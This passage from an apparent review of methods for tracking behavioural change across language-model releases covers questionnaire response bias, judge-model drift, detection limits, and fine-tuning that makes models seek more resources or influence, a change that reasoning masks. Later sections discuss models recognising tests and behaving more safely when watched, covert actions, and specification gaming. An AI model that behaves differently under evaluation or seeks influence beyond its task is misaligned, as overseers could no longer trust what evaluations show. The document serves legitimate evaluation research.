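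| Score on a scale of reverse-keyed items only | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Score on a balanced scale | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A researcher who used only forward items would report a fall in neuroticism of 0.6 points, which is one standard deviation if scores have a standard deviation of 0.6. A researcher who used only reverse-keyed items, and flipped the answers as usual so that a high score means more neuroticism, would report a rise of the same size. Only the balanced scale shows that the trait stayed the same. A test of measurement invariance could easily miss the problem on either unbalanced scale, because all the items shift together.

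Meyer and colleagues found less bias in the ten proprietary models, which were the most capable, than in the 46 open ones. Their index of bias averaged 0.23 for the proprietary models and 0.48 for the open ones, compared with 0.09 for the average person. Larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones, and the relation between size and bias was not significant for any of the five traits.

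If newer releases are also less biased because they are more capable, scores on one-way scales could drift across generations without any change in the trait. This is an inference, because Meyer and colleagues compared different models at about the same time and did not follow a series of releases. Proprietary models also differ from open ones in more than capability. But such biases can change, as the yes-or-no bias of the model described earlier did when it shrank over seven weeks. The false trend could go in either direction, because some models lean toward the high end of a scale and others toward the low end.

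Balancing the items does not remove social desirability bias. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' answers shifted toward the socially desirable end of each trait by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they answered more items. A model that chooses the admirable answer will deny worrying and say it stays calm, as a calm person would, so the equation gives it a lower trait level. The shift was larger in more capable models, so it could produce a false trend toward better character.

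### Do the answers survive rewording and predict behavior?

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models well-known questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Most models were about as consistent as people when the researchers reworded the items, but reversing the order of the answer options changed many answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism one. A model answering at random on a five-point scale would keep about 20%.

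Jung and colleagues then compared the questionnaire scores with the models' behavior in practical tasks. For sexism, they counted stereotyped words in reference letters for men and women, and for racism, they compared the neighborhoods that models recommended to Black and white users. Models that scored lower on the sexism or racism questionnaire tended to show more of that bias in the tasks. Scores for the different moral values had at best weak positive correlations with the advice models gave on everyday dilemmas.

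These correlations come from only 16 models, because one other could not do the practical tasks. With so few, a true correlation of zero could easily appear as anything from about −0.5 to 0.5. Even so, the results give little reason to trust the questionnaires. Within several model families, larger models scored lower on racism but recommended neighborhoods more unequally. If successive releases followed the same pattern, questionnaire scores would improve while the models treated users worse.

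Other studies found a similarly weak connection between models' self-reports and their behavior. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that models' self-described traits were stable but did not consistently predict how the models behaved in tasks. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), the average association between self-reports and measured behavior was 0.04. An analyst who saw a record of the model's past behavior did better, at 0.28.

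*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that a fine-grained questionnaire could predict a model's behavior about as well as people's intentions predict their own behavior, as long as the questions and the task came in the same session. A standard personality inventory did far worse. When the task came in a separate session, the link disappeared for sycophancy but remained for honesty and for a test of implicit associations. This suggests that the link for sycophancy came from the model staying consistent with its earlier answers, while the other two reflect something more lasting.

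Two questionnaires that are supposed to measure the same thing can also give different results. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' political answers in Spanish and English. GPT-3.5 gave more right-wing economic answers in Spanish on one popular test, but not on another. It would therefore be worth checking the reported rightward shift across GPT releases with a second questionnaire before treating it as a general change in political leaning.

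### The case for using these tests anyway

In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) argues that changing the respondent changes what a score could mean, so evidence that a questionnaire works for people does not carry over to models. Evidence that one version of a model answers consistently also does not carry over to the next version. *Position* (2025) calls on researchers to stop giving AI tests designed for humans and to develop tests specifically for AI.

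But a test can be useful without measuring a human trait. A questionnaire has fixed prompts and fixed scoring, so researchers can repeat it exactly and see whether a model's answers have changed. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave each of seven questionnaires to nine models, five times in Chinese and five times in English. From a model's answers and the pattern of items it left unanswered, a classifier identified the right model about 84% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. When trained on answers in one language and tested on answers in the other, it was still right 73% to 78% of the time.

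This shows that models have recognizable patterns of answers, and Meyer and colleagues do not really contradict it. They found that a model's response bias is fairly stable within one type of instrument, so the bias would help a classifier recognize the model. They go slightly too far in concluding that the profiles are not properties of the models, because the bias is a property of the model, even if it is not the trait the questionnaire is named after. If a new release answers the same items differently, its behavior has changed, but calling it "more agreeable" requires further evidence.

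Researchers also have to record which items a model refuses or fails to answer. In the study by Shao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave no valid answer to 38% of the items even after several attempts, compared with 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Shao and colleagues averaged only the valid answers, which can create another false trend. For example, a model that answers five items with a 5 and five with a 3 has an average of 4. If the next release declines three of the items that got a 3 and answers the rest as before, its average rises to 4.4.

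### Checking the test against itself and against known changes

Kaplan, who criticized earlier studies of drift for not stating how small a change they could detect, has built a test with a stated detection limit. He used two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. The main measure was self-interest, or whether a model turned down options that would give it more resources or influence than its task required. It used 30 questions, each worded six ways, and another language model classified the replies.

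In the null test, every version of a model answered all the questions twice, and Kaplan compared the two sets of answers. Since the model was the same, any difference had to be noise. Over 40 comparisons, the differences averaged 0.6 percentage points, but a typical individual difference was about 3 points in either direction. Two of the 40 were statistically significant, as expected by chance. A 3-point gap between two releases on this test could therefore easily be noise.

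A null test run on one machine may understate the noise. Kaplan found that readings of the unmodified Qwen varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. Researchers who compare releases tested months apart should therefore retest the old release alongside the new one if they still can.

Kaplan also checked whether the test could detect changes of known size. He further trained copies of each model on 6,000 medical questions with answers, varying the share of harmful answers from 0% to 100%. He compared them with a copy trained only on correct answers, because any further training can change a model. With reasoning off, Qwen's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points even when all the medical advice was correct.

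Every comparison paired two versions' answers to the same questions. Suppose an old version gives the safe answer to three questions 95%, 80% and 50% of the time, and a new version does so 90%, 75% and 45% of the time. The averages, 75% and 70%, look hard to tell apart because the questions differ so much, but the 5-point fall on every question is much clearer evidence of a change. Kaplan treats the six wordings of a question as one unit because the answers to them are too similar to count as separate evidence.

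The smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time is about 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, this was roughly 3 percentage points for Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points for Llama or for Qwen with reasoning off. Halving the smallest detectable change would take four times as many questions. Very rare behavior needs far more data, with about 4,000 independent replies from each model needed to tell a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%.

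When the test finds no change, Kaplan reports how large a change the test could have missed. With reasoning on, the Qwen copy trained on 75% harmful advice gave the safe answer 1.2 points less often than the comparison copy, and the data are consistent with a real difference of up to 3 points either way.

### Changes that disappear when the model reasons

That Qwen copy had in fact changed a great deal. When Kaplan switched off its reasoning, it gave the safe answer 30 percentage points less often than the comparison copy. The table shows the change in the rate of safe answers on self-interest, in percentage points.

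| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | Not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | Not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

A few sentences of reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run, the drop at 75% harmful advice was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens of reasoning. The reasoning did not seem to conceal bad intentions, since it was about as safe as the answers that followed. Kaplan suggests that the training mainly affected direct answers, because its examples contained no reasoning, or that reasoning lets the model's original safety training take effect again. Reasoning also pushes every version toward 100% safe answers, which leaves less room for a difference, but this can't account for a gap of 30 points.

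The reasoning setting could also create a false trend between releases. The unmodified Qwen gave the safe answer on 96% of the self-interest questions with reasoning on and 83% with it off. If a developer released the same model twice, with reasoning on by default only the second time, a researcher who used the default settings would find an improvement of 13 percentage points.

It is unclear how far the hidden change extends to other models. Kaplan tested only two models, of 8 and 9 billion parameters, and induced the changes deliberately. The study included no closed models or ordinary developer updates, covered only three kinds of behavior, and used only one training run for most doses. Reasoning might hide much less of the change in a larger model, or in one whose harmful training included reasoning. The null test and the paired questions do not depend on these results, and researchers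 can use both on any model they can query repeatedly.

### When the judge changes

Many studies use a language model to grade replies, and developers update this judge as well as the model being tested. Suppose a model scored 60 out of 100 last year, and its successor scores 66 this year with a newer judge. If the new judge also gives 66 to last year's replies, the six-point rise came entirely from the change of judge.

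People often assume that newer judges are stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this by having old and new versions of three open models grade the same research proposals:

- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation.
- Gemma 4 seemed stricter than Gemma 3, but on ordinary proposals the difference was too small to be sure of.
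- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and the faults it listed still distinguished good proposals from flawed ones, but its scores had become nearly useless.

If a new judge is uniformly more lenient, a researcher can correct for this by subtracting the difference. That doesn't work if the new judge ranks the replies differently, and no correction can recover differences between replies that all received the same score. Giving both versions of a judge the same background facts did not remove the gap between them, so a difference in knowledge alone does not explain it.

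The judge's errors mostly cancel out if the same judge grades both releases, as Kaplan points out. The judge doesn't need to be more capable than the models it grades, as long as it makes the same errors with both. The errors may not cancel out if the judge misreads the new release's writing style. The simplest precaution is to keep all the old replies so that a later judge can grade old and new together.

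*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes that a continuously monitored service keep a fixed set of replies that people have already graded, and have the current judge regrade some of them at regular intervals. Because the replies are fixed, the judge must have changed if its grades move away from the human ones. This method detected the replacement of one Gemini judge by another in all 60 trials and never attributed the change to the product. It also correctly identified the source of 110 of 120 false alarms caused by a stricter grading prompt. Without such a check, a common method that tests for a change after every new reply raised a false alarm in 75% of cases where nothing had changed.

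However, the fixed replies have to resemble the ones researchers care about. Zhang and Yang found that Gemma 4 was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on specially chosen proposals but by only 0.11 on ordinary ones. Subtracting the first figure from ordinary scores would overcorrect them.

### When newer models recognize the test

Leading models can tell tests from ordinary use well above chance when researchers ask them to classify transcripts, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). Kaplan cites evidence that this ability grows with model size. Newer models are often larger or more capable, so they may recognize tests more often, but the evidence on size doesn't show this directly.

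A test's average result could change because more models recognize it, as could happen with Asch's experiment when more participants already know about it. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply 20% of the time when it doesn't recognize the test and 10% of the time when it does. If recognition rises from 20% of the questions in one release to 60% in the next, the rate of harmful replies falls from 18% to 14%, although the new release is no safer in ordinary use. This false trend would be smaller if recognition had less effect on behavior. If recognition lowered the rate only from 20% to 19%, the same increase in recognition would produce a fall of 0.4 points.

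The evidence on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* notes that models that say they are in a test often behave more safely. But this is a correlation, and it may arise because obviously harmful requests both look like tests and are easier to refuse. Experiments that add or remove thoughts about being in a test provide better evidence, and these changes affected how often models took covert actions. However, Knecht and colleagues (2026), whose results Kaplan summarizes, found that such thoughts had little effect on the behavior of reasoning models.

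Kaplan's results also suggest that recognizing a test has a small effect, at least for changes that nobody is trying to hide. His questions looked very much like tests, with an average rating of 6 out of 7, but the ones that looked most like tests did not show more or less change than the others. When he put 100 harmful medical answers in the conversation before each question, Qwen mentioned being in a test on 75% of the questions, compared with 11% to 15% normally, and its rate of safe answers hardly changed. With reasoning on, though, Qwen was already giving the safe answer about 95% of the time, so recognizing the test could not have made it look much safer.

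Recognition may matter more for familiar questionnaires. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots to answer mental health questionnaires as if they were therapy clients. One version of ChatGPT scored 12 out of 21 on a standard anxiety questionnaire when the items came one at a time, which would count as moderate anxiety in a person. It scored 0 when all the items came in a single prompt. ChatGPT and Grok often identified the complete questionnaires and then gave healthy answers, but Gemini often still reported severe symptoms after identifying them. Seeing all the items together may also have affected the answers in other ways.

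How often models mention that they are being tested is an unreliable measure of how often they recognize a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that such remarks were extremely rare, but treats the count as a lower bound, because a model may recognize a test without saying so and developers often reveal only part of its reasoning. A newer release could therefore appear to recognize fewer tests because its developer shows less of its reasoning.
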